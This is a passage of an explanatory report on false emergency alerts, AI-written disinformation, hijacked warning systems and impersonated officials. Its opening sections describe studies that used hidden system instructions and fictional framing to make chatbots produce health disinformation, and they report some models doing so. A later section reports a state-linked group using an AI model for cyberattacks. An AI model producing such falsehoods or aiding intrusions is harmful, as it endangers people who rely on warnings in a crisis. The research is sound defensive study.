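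Businesses that build a product on a language model can also give it standing instructions that users never see. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, used this feature to tell five models to answer health questions wrongly in a formal, scientific tone. They put ten questions to each model twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were false. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave a false answer every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 of 20 times. The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. During an outbreak, someone could use the same method to set up a fake helpline that seems polite and knowledgeable to callers.

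A newer study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), tested six chatbots that the public uses. Each chatbot received 90 requests in late November 2025 about six false claims, for example that vaccines cause autism. Thirty of the requests asked for the falsehood directly, and the other 60 disguised the request with an invented character or a fictional setting.

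| Chatbot | False content from 30 direct requests | False content from 60 disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |

Gemini would have appeared safe if tested only with direct requests. ChatGPT and Gemini had both improved on direct requests since 2023, while Copilot had become worse, so results like these go out of date quickly.

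The two perfect scores show that a company can make a chatbot that resists these requests. But this protects the public only if other chatbots resist too, because a hoaxer needs just one that complies. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which anyone can download, produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested. Even the most resistant model in the study produced it in 35 of 50 cases.

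These safeguards would probably work less well against false alerts than against false cures. A model can learn that vaccines do not cause autism, because that is always true. But "Chlorine is leaking on Mill Road, so stay indoors and close your windows" is good advice during a leak and a false alarm at any other time. Emergency planners also need sentences like it for drills. A model asked to write one usually has no way to check whether there is a leak or who is asking.

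However, a hoaxer hardly needs AI to write one sentence. AI is more useful for producing a long leaflet in a scientific tone, versions in ten languages, or a chatbot that can answer a doubtful reader's questions.

### How far a chatbot can change people's minds

The largest experiment on persuasion by chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each model had instructions to argue for one side. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average setup, they moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

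Most false messages in an emergency are not conversations, so it matters how the effect of a conversation compares with that of a written message. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.94 points (41%) more than a 200-word message did. That implies the message alone shifted views by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2). About two-fifths of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

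Facts, or claims that looked like facts, persuaded people most. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. The model's size mattered less than how its developer had trained it, so a persuasive chatbot need not be expensive. Extra training raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from the previous year.

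The more persuasive settings were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they had compared with professional ones, to assess 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it had other instructions. They also estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. It moved people by 15.9 points and made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The number of false claims in one conversation is therefore:

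Most persuasive settings: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

Average settings: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive, so the false claims themselves do not seem to have been what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts probably runs out of true ones. The result is mildly encouraging for health departments and fire services, because it suggests they would lose little persuasive power by sticking to the truth.

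### Would it work during an emergency?

A shift of nine points could mean that nearly everyone moved a little, rather than that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Moving a slider also takes almost no effort, whereas a parent who leaves a sealed house because of a message has to put the children in a car and drive past neighbours who are staying.

Time is another difference. Nine minutes is almost as long as the CDC gives people to undress and start washing after a chemical exposure, and someone with burning eyes is unlikely to spend it debating with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey.

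That doubt matters less in an emergency, when people are already searching for information. Detail may also be more dangerous in a false warning than in a political argument. Wood and colleagues found that longer alerts make people less inclined to look for confirmation, so a detailed false message could discourage the checking that would expose it.

The persuasion results therefore probably apply best to outbreaks and to the long hours people spend indoors after a release of radioactive material, when they have time to read and ask questions, and least to the first minutes of a gas leak. Nobody has measured whether AI-written text changes what people do in any of these situations.

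### Wrong answers to honest questions

In March 2026, about a third of US adults said they used AI for health information or advice (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, 2026). In a survey early that year, 65% of people who used AI this way said a major reason was that they wanted a quick answer. Presumably, more people would want a quick answer in an emergency.

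In one of the best-documented injuries, a 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which poisoned him, and he was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment and never saw the conversation, so it is impossible to say whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, or mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose and the man misunderstood.

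Tests of chatbots on questions about fallout or toxic gas are hard to find, so this section uses tests on general health instead. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 audit in which researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each. They judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that a person who followed them without professional advice might choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The chatbots declined to answer only twice and rarely expressed doubt.

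The researchers designed the questions to draw out bad answers, so half is too high for ordinary use. The models are also old now. The pattern of mistakes is more useful than the total. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, while questions with a fixed set of answers did much better. A frightened person is likely to ask "What should I do?" rather than "Does boiling water remove radioactive material?" The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, about which doctors have published a great deal, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. No one knows how they would have done on an industrial chemical whose effects most doctors have never treated.

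People also tend to put what they have already heard into their questions. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes experiments in which chatbots repeated false medical details that researchers had included in a question. A short built-in warning to the model reduced the problem. During the salt rush of 2011, a Chinese shopper might have asked how much salt to eat to protect against radiation. The safe reply is that salt does not work, but a chatbot that answered the question as asked would have suggested an amount and might have given a reason. Language models often support false health claims with causes and scientific-sounding reasons, according to the review *Generative AI and health misinformation*, and a reason makes a claim more plausible and easier to remember.

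Advice can also be wrong because it is outdated, since a language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. Many chatbots now search the web as well, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that they may find unreliable pages and may not recognise them as such. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy errors, including outdated information, in 20%.

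People can exploit this weakness by publishing false claims for chatbots to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false stories in circulation. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false story 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Web access had led them to answer more questions about recent events, but had not made them better at judging sources.

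False claims can also enter a model's training text, but that takes months, so search results are the greater danger in a sudden emergency. In the Columbian Chemicals hoax, few residents seem to have visited the cloned news websites. But a chatbot answering residents' questions might have retrieved those sites and repeated their claims without the odd address or clumsy layout that could have made a human reader suspicious.

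Officials can see a rumour on social media and reply to it, but only the company that runs a chatbot can see what it has told people. If 500 residents near a leak received the same wrong answer, the fire service might learn of it only when they appeared in the street. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have done little harm in emergencies.

### A mistake about a ship's cargo

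Officials use chatbots too. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report prepared using AI circulated in the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

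The report was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the material on board the ship, according to *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack* (Orland, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to go through intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and it had combined public information with secret intercepts. Officials discovered the error while forces were preparing to board the ship with air support, and called off the operation.

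The story comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. One said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war." The second remark is an opinion, and nobody can know what the ship's crew or the Chinese government would have done. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear how officials caught the mistake, which would be the most useful detail.

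When a freight train derails, firefighters have to work out from its manifest what is leaking. If they consulted a chatbot and it confused two chemicals with similar names, they might wrongly order people to shelter instead of evacuating, or vice versa. Residents would have little reason to doubt the order, because it would come through the usual channels from the real fire service, which, unlike an impostor, already has their trust.

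The military had some time to check before its forces reached the ship. A town beside a derailed train may have only minutes, but someone can still read the manifest or phone the company that shipped the chemical before the order goes out.

### What AI-written guidance does well

The GPT-3 experiment also gave some reason for hope, because people found the model's accurate tweets easier to understand than accurate tweets by humans. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue from this that AI authorship has no bearing on whether a text is true. They worry that labels on AI-written material would make readers distrust good information and trust unlabeled material too much. Both were among the three researchers behind the GPT-3 experiment, so their paper is not independent support. Their argument is still sound, and a health department can make the public safer by using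 AI to shorten a muddled warning.

Chatbots do not always write clearly, however. In the February 2025 audit, the researchers rated the language of all five as difficult, suited to a university graduate. GPT-3 was writing tweets, which have to be short, while the chatbots in the audit had no length limit. An agency can ask a model for short sentences and plain words, but members of the public who type a hurried question may not think to do so.

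Translation may be the greatest benefit of AI-written safety guidance. Few fire services have someone on duty at 4 a.m. who can write in Somali or Vietnamese, and residents who get no warning in a language they know must depend on neighbours. But DeVerna and colleagues report that chatbots' health answers are considerably less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English. Small words in a translated warning need particular care, since confusing "inside" with "outside" would reverse the instruction. It is sensible to prepare and check translations of the standard messages in advance, so that only the place and time have to be added during an emergency.

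AI can also answer more people at once than a switchboard can. WHO used AI chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic to give guidance and counter misinformation. During Hawaii's false missile alert, some callers did not get through. A chatbot connected to the emergency agency's announcements could have told them the alert was false, but only after the agency had posted its denial.

An official chatbot can give each resident a different reply, so an agency cannot check them all before they are sent, as it can with a single warning. This is a good reason to limit the chatbot to approved answers during an emergency, even if that makes it less helpful with unusual questions.

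### A resident asks whether to leave

Suppose a nuclear plant is about to release radioactive material, and a resident downwind asks a chatbot, "Should I leave?" The cloud will reach the resident's street at 6 p.m. and be gone by 8 p.m. While the cloud is overhead, a person receives 10 units of radiation an hour outdoors or in a car, and 4 in a house. Driving out of the area takes an hour. These figures are illustrative and leave out radiation from dust that settles on the ground.

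| Where and when | Dose if they stay | Dose if they leave | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwind, 4 p.m. | 2 hours × 4 = 8 | 0 | Leave |
| Downwind, 6 p.m., clear roads | 2 hours × 4 = 8 | 1 hour × 10 = 10 | Stay |
| Downwind, 6 p.m., traffic stuck until 8 p.m. | 2 hours × 4 = 8 | 2 hours × 10 = 20 | Stay |
| Upwind, 6 p.m., road crosses the cloud for half an hour | 0 | ½ hour × 10 = 5 | Stay |

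The usual advice to go indoors and stay there is right in three of the four cases. A chatbot that gave only this general advice would mislead the family who asked at 4 p.m., when they still had time to get away. To do better, it would need the resident's address, the time, the wind, the traffic and the plant's condition, which even the engineers may not know for certain.

Searching the web would help only if the chatbot found the latest order for the right place. At 6 p.m. it might repeat advice from a 4:30 news story reporting that people downwind should leave. The story would be genuine and the summary accurate, but following the advice would take the family into the cloud. In Toledo, the evacuation and shelter orders covered different distances, so a chatbot that had found only the first order could not have given useful advice to people two miles from the tank.

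A chatbot's advice should be compared with the resident's other options. After the false Pickering alert, the nuclear regulator's website could not handle the traffic, and a neighbour may know no more than the resident. A chatbot that replied within seconds, "Go indoors now, close the windows, and check whether officials have told your street to leave," would give better advice than many people would get elsewhere. That reply is right for everyone in the table who asks at 6 p.m., and the family who asked at 4 p.m. would find the evacuation order by following it, if officials had issued one by then.

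## How can a false alert reach people through an official warning system?

An intruder who breaks into an official warning system can send false alerts that arrive with the right sound and sender's name. The usual advice to check a doubtful warning with an official source then fails, because the false warning comes from that source. A hijacked channel differs from a lookalike, which is a screenshot, video or text message that imitates an official warning but never passed through the system.

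### From an emergency office to a phone

In the United States, most official warnings can pass through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA runs. Only an alerting authority, a body permitted to send public warnings through an official system, may use it. Well over a thousand counties, states, tribes and federal agencies are alerting authorities. Each has signed an agreement with FEMA that limits where it can send alerts and what kinds it can send.

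Suppose chlorine is leaking in one county. The duty officer logs in to alerting software, marks the danger area on a map and writes the message. The software converts the message to the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format with separate fields for the type of danger, its urgency, the area, the instructions and the expiry time. It also adds a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued the message and that nobody has changed it. Computers at IPAWS check the signature and confirm that the county may send this kind of alert for this area. If either check fails, IPAWS does not distribute the alert.

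An alert that passes goes out by several routes at once. Wireless Emergency Alerts are the loud messages that phone companies broadcast from their masts to every compatible mobile phone in the area, without needing anyone's number. The Emergency Alert System interrupts radio and television. Each station has a receiver that checks IPAWS for new alerts and can put them on air automatically. Sirens are often separate, with a city or an industrial plant controlling its own.

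The signature checks do not extend to phones, which display any alert the network broadcasts without checking which county wrote it. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed in a shielded laboratory that phones would also display a false alert from a transmitter imitating a network's mast. Such a transmitter would reach only people nearby.

Radio and television stations also monitor one another and automatically repeat alerts, so a warning can still spread when the internet is down. This older relay does not use signatures. In October 2014 *The Bobby Bones Show*, an American radio programme, played recorded tones from an old national test, and equipment in several states passed them on as a real alert. The presenter had been complaining about a test and was not trying to deceive anyone. The programme's owner, iHeart, paid a $1 million penalty.

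Since December 2023, a US station that receives an alert through the relay has had to look for a version from IPAWS and use that instead. If it finds none, the station can still pass on the relayed alert. Forbidding this would make the relay useless during an internet failure, when people would need it most.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The county keeps its private key secret. Anyone may know its public key, and a certificate from a trusted body confirms that the public key belongs to the county. Signing and checking an alert takes four steps:

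1. The county's software calculates a "fingerprint" of the alert, a number that depends on every character in it. Changing "stay inside" to "go outside" produces a different number.
2. The software combines the fingerprint with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the alert.
3. The receiving computer calculates a fingerprint from the text it has received.
4. It then uses the public key to recover the original fingerprint from the signature. If the two fingerprints match, it accepts the alert.

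A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows the arithmetic. The public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. Suppose the alert's fingerprint is 4:

Signing: 4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16

Checking: 16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4

The signature is 16, and checking it gives 4, which matches the alert's fingerprint, so the computer accepts the alert. If someone changes the wording on the way and the fingerprint becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, and the computer rejects the alert. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key in a minute. Real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits.

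A successful signature check shows that someone used the county's key, but not who used it or whether any chlorine is leaking. If an intruder logs in as the duty officer and writes a false alert, the software signs it as usual and all the later checks succeed. Signatures would not have stopped the mistaken alerts in Hawaii and Ontario either.

### Ukraine's Air Alert app

Some countries also rely on warning apps. Two Ukrainian companies, Ajax Systems and Stfalcon, created Air Alert in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, with support from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ajax Systems reports in *Fourth anniversary of the Air Alert app* that the app covers six types of threat and has been downloaded 46 million times. That is more than the country's population, so many people must have installed it more than once.

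According to the App Store page for Ajax Systems' air-raid alert app, *Повітряна тривога*, an operator at a regional administration receives word of an air raid and enters it at a control console. The app then alerts everyone who has chosen that region, even if their phones are on silent.

Ukraine's air force gives the Air Alert app's team verified information about drones and cruise missiles, its spokesman Yurii Ihnat said in 24 Канал's *Чи вплинув злам застосунку "Повітряна тривога" на роботу військових* (2026). Ballistic missiles are harder to warn about this way because they arrive so quickly. Ihnat also stressed that the app is an additional channel outside the air force's own systems. Most users probably never think about that distinction, since the app is on their phone and its alerts have usually been correct.

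### The false alerts of November 2026

Late on 1 November 2026, the Air Alert app sent people in Kyiv and other regions false warnings of a radiation hazard, a chemical threat and street fighting. The app had 6.6 million active users that January, according to *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026), but it is not known how many of them received the messages. A reporter in Kyiv who received several found that they looked genuine and came with the voice the app uses for real emergencies.

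One message was less convincing. According to Meduza's *Zelensky confirms Ukrainian hackers breached Russia's emergency alert app in retaliation* (2026), it was in Russian, began with "Hi!" and ended with "Don't worry, the Oreshnik is coming!" The Oreshnik is a Russian ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The message also linked to the Telegram channel of Hitcore Corp, a previously unknown hacking group that claimed responsibility.

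The air force quickly announced that the enemy had probably compromised the app and told people to ignore the messages, adding, "There is no radiation threat!" According to Open Magazine's *Ukraine Alert App Hacked, Sends False Nuclear Warnings*, the false alerts were gone about an hour later, and at around 2 a.m. the app's operators said they were gradually restoring the service.

The developers gave more detail a few days later, in 24 Канал's *Розробники "Повітряної тривоги" дали розлогий коментар про злам застосунка* (2026). The intruders had reached the control panel that the duty operator uses, but not the software on people's phones. Engineers shut down the servers and the panel, and had notifications working again within two hours. The map of incoming drones and missiles took much longer to restore. It was back by 13 November, but users had to confirm their identity through Diia, the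 government's digital identity app, to see it. The air force had asked for this restriction, according to The Village Україна's *Застосунок «Повітряна тривога» відновив роботу після кібератаки* (2026). Alerts still need no login. Before the full restoration, the developers audited the system's security with the ministry and strengthened its protection.

Shutting down the servers stopped real alerts as well as false ones. Ukrainian officials had just warned that Russia might launch another large strike within days. If it had come that night, people who relied only on the app might have missed the alert. Others still had the sirens and the national warning system, which the State Emergency Service said was working normally. People in the capital also had the city's separate app, Kyiv Digital.

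Ukraine's government blamed Russia, but Open Magazine reported at the time that nobody had independently confirmed this. None of the reports attributes the messages to AI. The intruders had little need for AI because the app provided the voice, the sound and the audience.

### How people reacted

Ukrainians mostly stayed calm, according to Ivan Slychko, an official at the government's Center for Countering Disinformation (Чиренко, 2026, *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"*). Slychko thought the attackers wanted people to distrust the warning system and feel unprotected. A government has an interest in saying that an attack on its citizens failed, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who received the alerts. Still, there are no known reports of crowded hospitals, a rush for iodine tablets or deaths.

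Several things may have kept the harm down. The messages claimed too many disasters at once, and the one about the Oreshnik read like a taunt. Ukrainians had also lived with air raid alerts for more than four years and knew where else to check. The National's *Fake alerts warn of nuclear attack after Ukraine and Russian systems hacked* (2026) reports that the messages told people to remain indoors, which is sensible during an air raid, so even those who believed the alerts may have done nothing risky. The harm could be much worse if the population had never used such an app, or if the message told people to leave.

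False rumours then spread that the hackers could now see the location of every phone with the app, and that the app contained a virus. These rumours may have done more damage than the alerts. The developers replied that the app does not collect personal data, and called the rumours a deliberate attempt to make people delete it. Some people evidently had deleted it, because the developers advised those who had removed it in a hurry to install it again. Anyone who did not reinstall it would have missed the next real alert. No figure for deletions is available.

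### The attack on Russia's emergency app

A few hours later, hackers broke into the app of Russia's Ministry of Emergency Situations. A Kyiv group called DC8044 claimed responsibility. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed in an interview that Ukraine had responded to the attack on Air Alert.

The false messages claimed that nuclear warheads were heading for every region of Russia, and urged people to gather food for three weeks and shelter in basements. They also appeared on the channels of regional emergency centres and in the messaging app Max. People in Moscow, St Petersburg, Belgorod and several other regions received them, according to 24 Канал's *Зеленский подтвердил взлом российской системы оповещения в ответ на кибератаку* (2026). Telling people to gather food is more dangerous than telling them to stay indoors, because someone without three weeks' food at home might go out to buy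 it.

The Volgograd region was under a real missile threat at the time. A resident who recognised the nuclear warning as a hoax might have ignored a genuine missile warning too. Nobody has reported that this happened, but any false alert during a real emergency carries this risk.

Like Ukraine's air force, the Russian ministry described its app as a supplementary source of information. It said the breach could not affect the main warning system, which uses sirens, loudspeakers, text messages, television and radio.

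### Earlier hijackings

Intruders have been putting false warnings on official channels for years. On 11 February 2013, viewers of a television station in Great Falls, Montana, heard that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. Police there said that four people called to check whether the warning was real. Stations in Michigan and New Mexico had similar intrusions. The stations had left the factory passwords on their alerting equipment, and the FCC told broadcasters across the country to change theirs.

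A false alarm in Dallas that came with no explanation caused far more trouble. Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, an intruder set off the city's 156 outdoor sirens, which sounded on and off for about an hour and a half. People phoned the emergency number to ask what the danger was. It received about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., roughly twice as many as usual, and some callers waited six minutes for an answer. Dallas is much larger than Great Falls, but size alone cannot account for the difference. The sirens could have meant almost anything, so people could not dismiss them as easily as a warning about zombies.

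Wartime hijackers have sent false warnings of more believable dangers. In 2023, hackers interrupted several Russian commercial radio stations with false warnings of air raids and missile strikes and told listeners to take shelter immediately, according to Antoniuk. The same year, the security company Group-IB reported that the group AnonGhost had broken into Red Alert, an Israeli app that warns of rockets. Some users received a false warning about a nuclear bomb. There is good evidence that the messages reached people in both cases, but little evidence of what those people did next.

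### What AI adds to a hijacking

A false alert sent through a hijacked official channel already has most of the features of a real alert that AI would otherwise have to imitate. Many alerts are short and follow a template, so an intruder may only have to choose a danger and a place.

AI is more useful when the intruder has to supply the words or the voice. In June 2023, radio stations in Russian regions bordering Ukraine broadcast a speech, in what sounded like Vladimir Putin's voice, that announced martial law and told people to evacuate. The Kremlin said that hackers had broken into the stations, and many observers took the speech for a deepfake. An intruder could also clone the voice of a station's regular announcer to broadcast a false chemical warning. The message in Kyiv was in Russian, which gave people a reason to suspect it because official alerts there are in Ukrainian. AI translation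 would have removed that reason.

AI can also help attackers break into a warning system. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Warning systems were not among the reported targets, but small radio stations and county emergency offices rarely have the security staff of a large company. But the Montana hoax required hardly any skill, and AI makes little difference where equipment still has its factory password.

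Even with AI, a skilled intruder controls only the channels they have broken into. Access to a warning system alone does not let them make the instruments at a chemical plant show a leak, or stop the fire service from saying on the radio that there is no leak.

### What AI adds to a lookalike

People who make lookalikes have more use for AI, because they have to imitate everything themselves. AI can produce a television bulletin in a familiar presenter's voice that names the right streets. But a screenshot of a phone alert is simple enough to fake with ordinary image software, and the text message in the Columbian Chemicals hoax was just as simple.

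Someone who sees a screenshot of an emergency alert for their own neighbourhood can ask whether any phone in the building sounded, because a lookalike does not set off the alert tone on nearby phones. The test can miss a real alert if those phones are switched off or too old to receive it, and a false alert will pass if an intruder has sent it through the official system.

People can also make fake copies of warning apps. In October 2023 the internet company Cloudflare found a website offering an altered copy of an Israeli rocket alert app. The copy collected contacts, messages and other personal data from the phones of people who installed it. Such copies make rumours like those about Air Alert easier to believe. They are also a reason to install warning apps only from an official store, as Air Alert's developers advised.

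### Which defences would help?

No single defence works against every kind of false alert.

| Defence | Forged message sent from outside | Intruder using an operator's account | Lookalike on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Stops it wherever a computer checks the signature | No effect | No effect |
| Stricter logins and permissions | Little effect | Makes entry harder and limits the area affected | No effect |
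| Approval by a second person | No effect | Usually stops it, if the second person uses a separate account and device | No effect |
| Independent channels | Help people recognise it | Help people recognise it | Help people recognise it |
| Rapid cancellation | Shortens the harm | Shortens the harm | May miss the people who saw it |

Engineers could extend signatures to the phone itself, so that it rejects alerts from a transmitter imitating a mast. Phones would then need the right keys for every country their owners visit, and a mistake with the keys could block a genuine warning. This would take a lot of work to counter a fairly local threat. Securing operators' accounts seems more urgent, because a false alert sent from one account can reach millions of people.

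Permissions can limit how many people a false alert reaches. If an account can send alerts to only one county, an intruder who steals it cannot alarm the whole state. But someone has to be able to warn everyone about a missile or a large radioactive cloud, and that person's account needs the strongest protection. Regional limits evidently did not contain the Air Alert intrusion, since the false messages reached Kyiv and other regions.

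Requiring a second person to approve an alert delays it. Hawaii introduced this requirement after the false missile alert, and it works well for a danger that is hours away, but a ballistic missile might land before the second officer has finished reading the message. Air Alert could keep single approval for air raids, which are frequent and urgent, and require a second person for radiation, chemical and street-fighting alerts, which are rare. For a chlorine leak, even a minute's delay could matter to people in the nearest houses, so the second officer would have to be on duty at all hours. A small county might have to share one with its neighbours.

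A second alert channel adds little protection if it relies on the same systems as the first. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of breaking into each of two channels in a given year. If the channels have nothing in common, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. If both take their messages from the same server, the chance of losing both is the chance of someone breaking into that server, 1 in 50. In November 2025 a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a commercial alert service, and towns and counties across the United States lost the use of it at the same time. Those that could also send alerts through IPAWS had a backup.

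Cancelling a false alert sent by an intruder is harder than correcting a staff error. After a staff error, a correction works best on the channel that carried the false alert, because it reaches the same people. After a break-in, people have good reason to doubt a correction on that channel, and the operators may have had to switch it off. Messages cancelling the threats followed the false Air Alert warnings, but users could not tell who had sent the cancellations. The air force's statement was more useful because it came through a separate channel. An agency therefore needs a correction ready for every channel it has, including those it expects to lose.

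A public list of genuine alerts would help people identify fake alerts that imitate official ones. The British government publishes its current and past emergency alerts on a web page, so anyone with a suspicious screenshot can look for the original. Such a page has to handle a sudden rush of visitors, which the Canadian nuclear regulator's website could not do after the Pickering alert. If the list copied its entries automatically from the warning system, it would also show a hijacked alert as genuine.

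### Alert reform in the United States

The FCC proposed several of these measures in October 2022. The proposal would have required broadcasters and phone companies to write plans for managing cybersecurity risks. Broadcasters would also have had to report break-ins to their alerting equipment within 72 hours, and phone companies would have had to ensure that phones displayed only valid alerts. Broadcasters objected to the cost, which would have fallen heavily on small stations.

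The FCC had not adopted these proposals by August 2025, when it opened a wider review of both the Emergency Alert System and Wireless Emergency Alerts. It asked basic questions, such as what the two systems should achieve, who should be able to send alerts and which technologies should carry them. The review was the main federal reform effort going into 2026. A redesign could fix some weaknesses of the old relay between stations, but it would take years to reach every transmitter.

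Stations can make the simplest security fixes without waiting for new rules. In November 2025 the FCC warned broadcasters that intruders had taken over equipment at several radio stations and broadcast emergency tones and obscene language. It advised stations to install security updates and change their factory passwords, much as it had after the Montana hoax.

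## What can impersonated officials and experts do, and how can real ones be verified?

Someone who cannot break into a warning system may still be able to imitate a trusted person. An impostor might post a video of a fake health minister, doctor or power plant spokesperson to mislead the public. They might also mislead responders by phoning a hospital or control room and posing as a fire commander or an employee of a laboratory or ministry.

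A caller impersonating an official or expert only has to persuade whoever is on duty, while someone posting a fake video has to reach and persuade many strangers, some of whom will check it. The person on duty may then pass on the false instruction in good faith and with real authority. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an ethics paper about deepfakes aimed at medical staff, calls a clinician deceived in this way an "unaware conduit."

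### False officials on the phone

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many recipients were current or former officials themselves. The impostors built rapport and then tried to get into the recipients' personal accounts, where they could find more people to approach. In December the FBI said the first cases dated back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists what the impostors asked for, including money transfers, copies of passports and introductions to other people.

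The best-known target was Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. *AI tech used to impersonate Rubio in messages* (Lee, 2025) describes a State Department cable about an impostor who used text messages, voicemail and the messaging app Signal to try to contact at least three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor. An unnamed official said that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated." Voice-cloning services need only 15 to 30 seconds of someone's speech, according to *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI* (Goldman, 2025), so a recording of one press briefing is enough to clone an official's voice.

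Similar methods have worked against companies. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The impostors then arranged a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The call convinced the employee that the message was real, and the employee transferred about $25 million.

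The American Hospital Association (2025) passed the FBI's first warning on to hospitals and told them to verify the source of such messages. No one is publicly known to have cloned the voice of a commander, or of someone at a laboratory or ministry, during the response to a CBRN emergency. Agencies might not disclose such a call, and a failed one might leave no record. But such calls may also be rare, because most impostors want money or access to accounts, which are easier to get from a finance department than from a fire crew.

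### False doctors and ministers on screen

Money also seems to be the usual motive for imitating medical experts. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) sorts these fakes into types. According to *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026), the types include product endorsements, disinformation, engagement farming (posting to attract clicks and followers) and phishing (tricking people into handing over personal data).

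In August 2025 a colleague told David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, that he was appearing on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of a conference talk so that he seemed to discuss "thermometer leg," a supposed symptom of the menopause, and recommend a supplement. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) found eight videos on the same account that imitated Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England. Until 2021 that agency advised England on infectious diseases and on chemical and radiation hazards, so a fake video of Selbie giving advice about a gas leak could also have seemed plausible.

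TikTok first told the university that the videos broke no rules, then limited their visibility. It banned the account only after Full Fact contacted the company on 24 September, about six weeks after Taylor-Robinson had learned of the videos. By then the most popular video had more than 365,000 views. The wife of one of his friends had almost believed it until her daughter said it was fake. During a gas leak, a false spokesperson might cause harm by deceiving people for only an hour.

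Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts that used AI-made health content to promote supplements, guides and misinformation. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers, counting people once for each account they followed. Some impostors need only a real official's name. *DOH Alerts Public on Scammers Posing as Health Secretary Edwin Mercado* (Damicog, 2026) reports that in October 2026 people were using the secretary's name in messages and calls to ask Filipinos for donations. The health department's warning did not mention AI.

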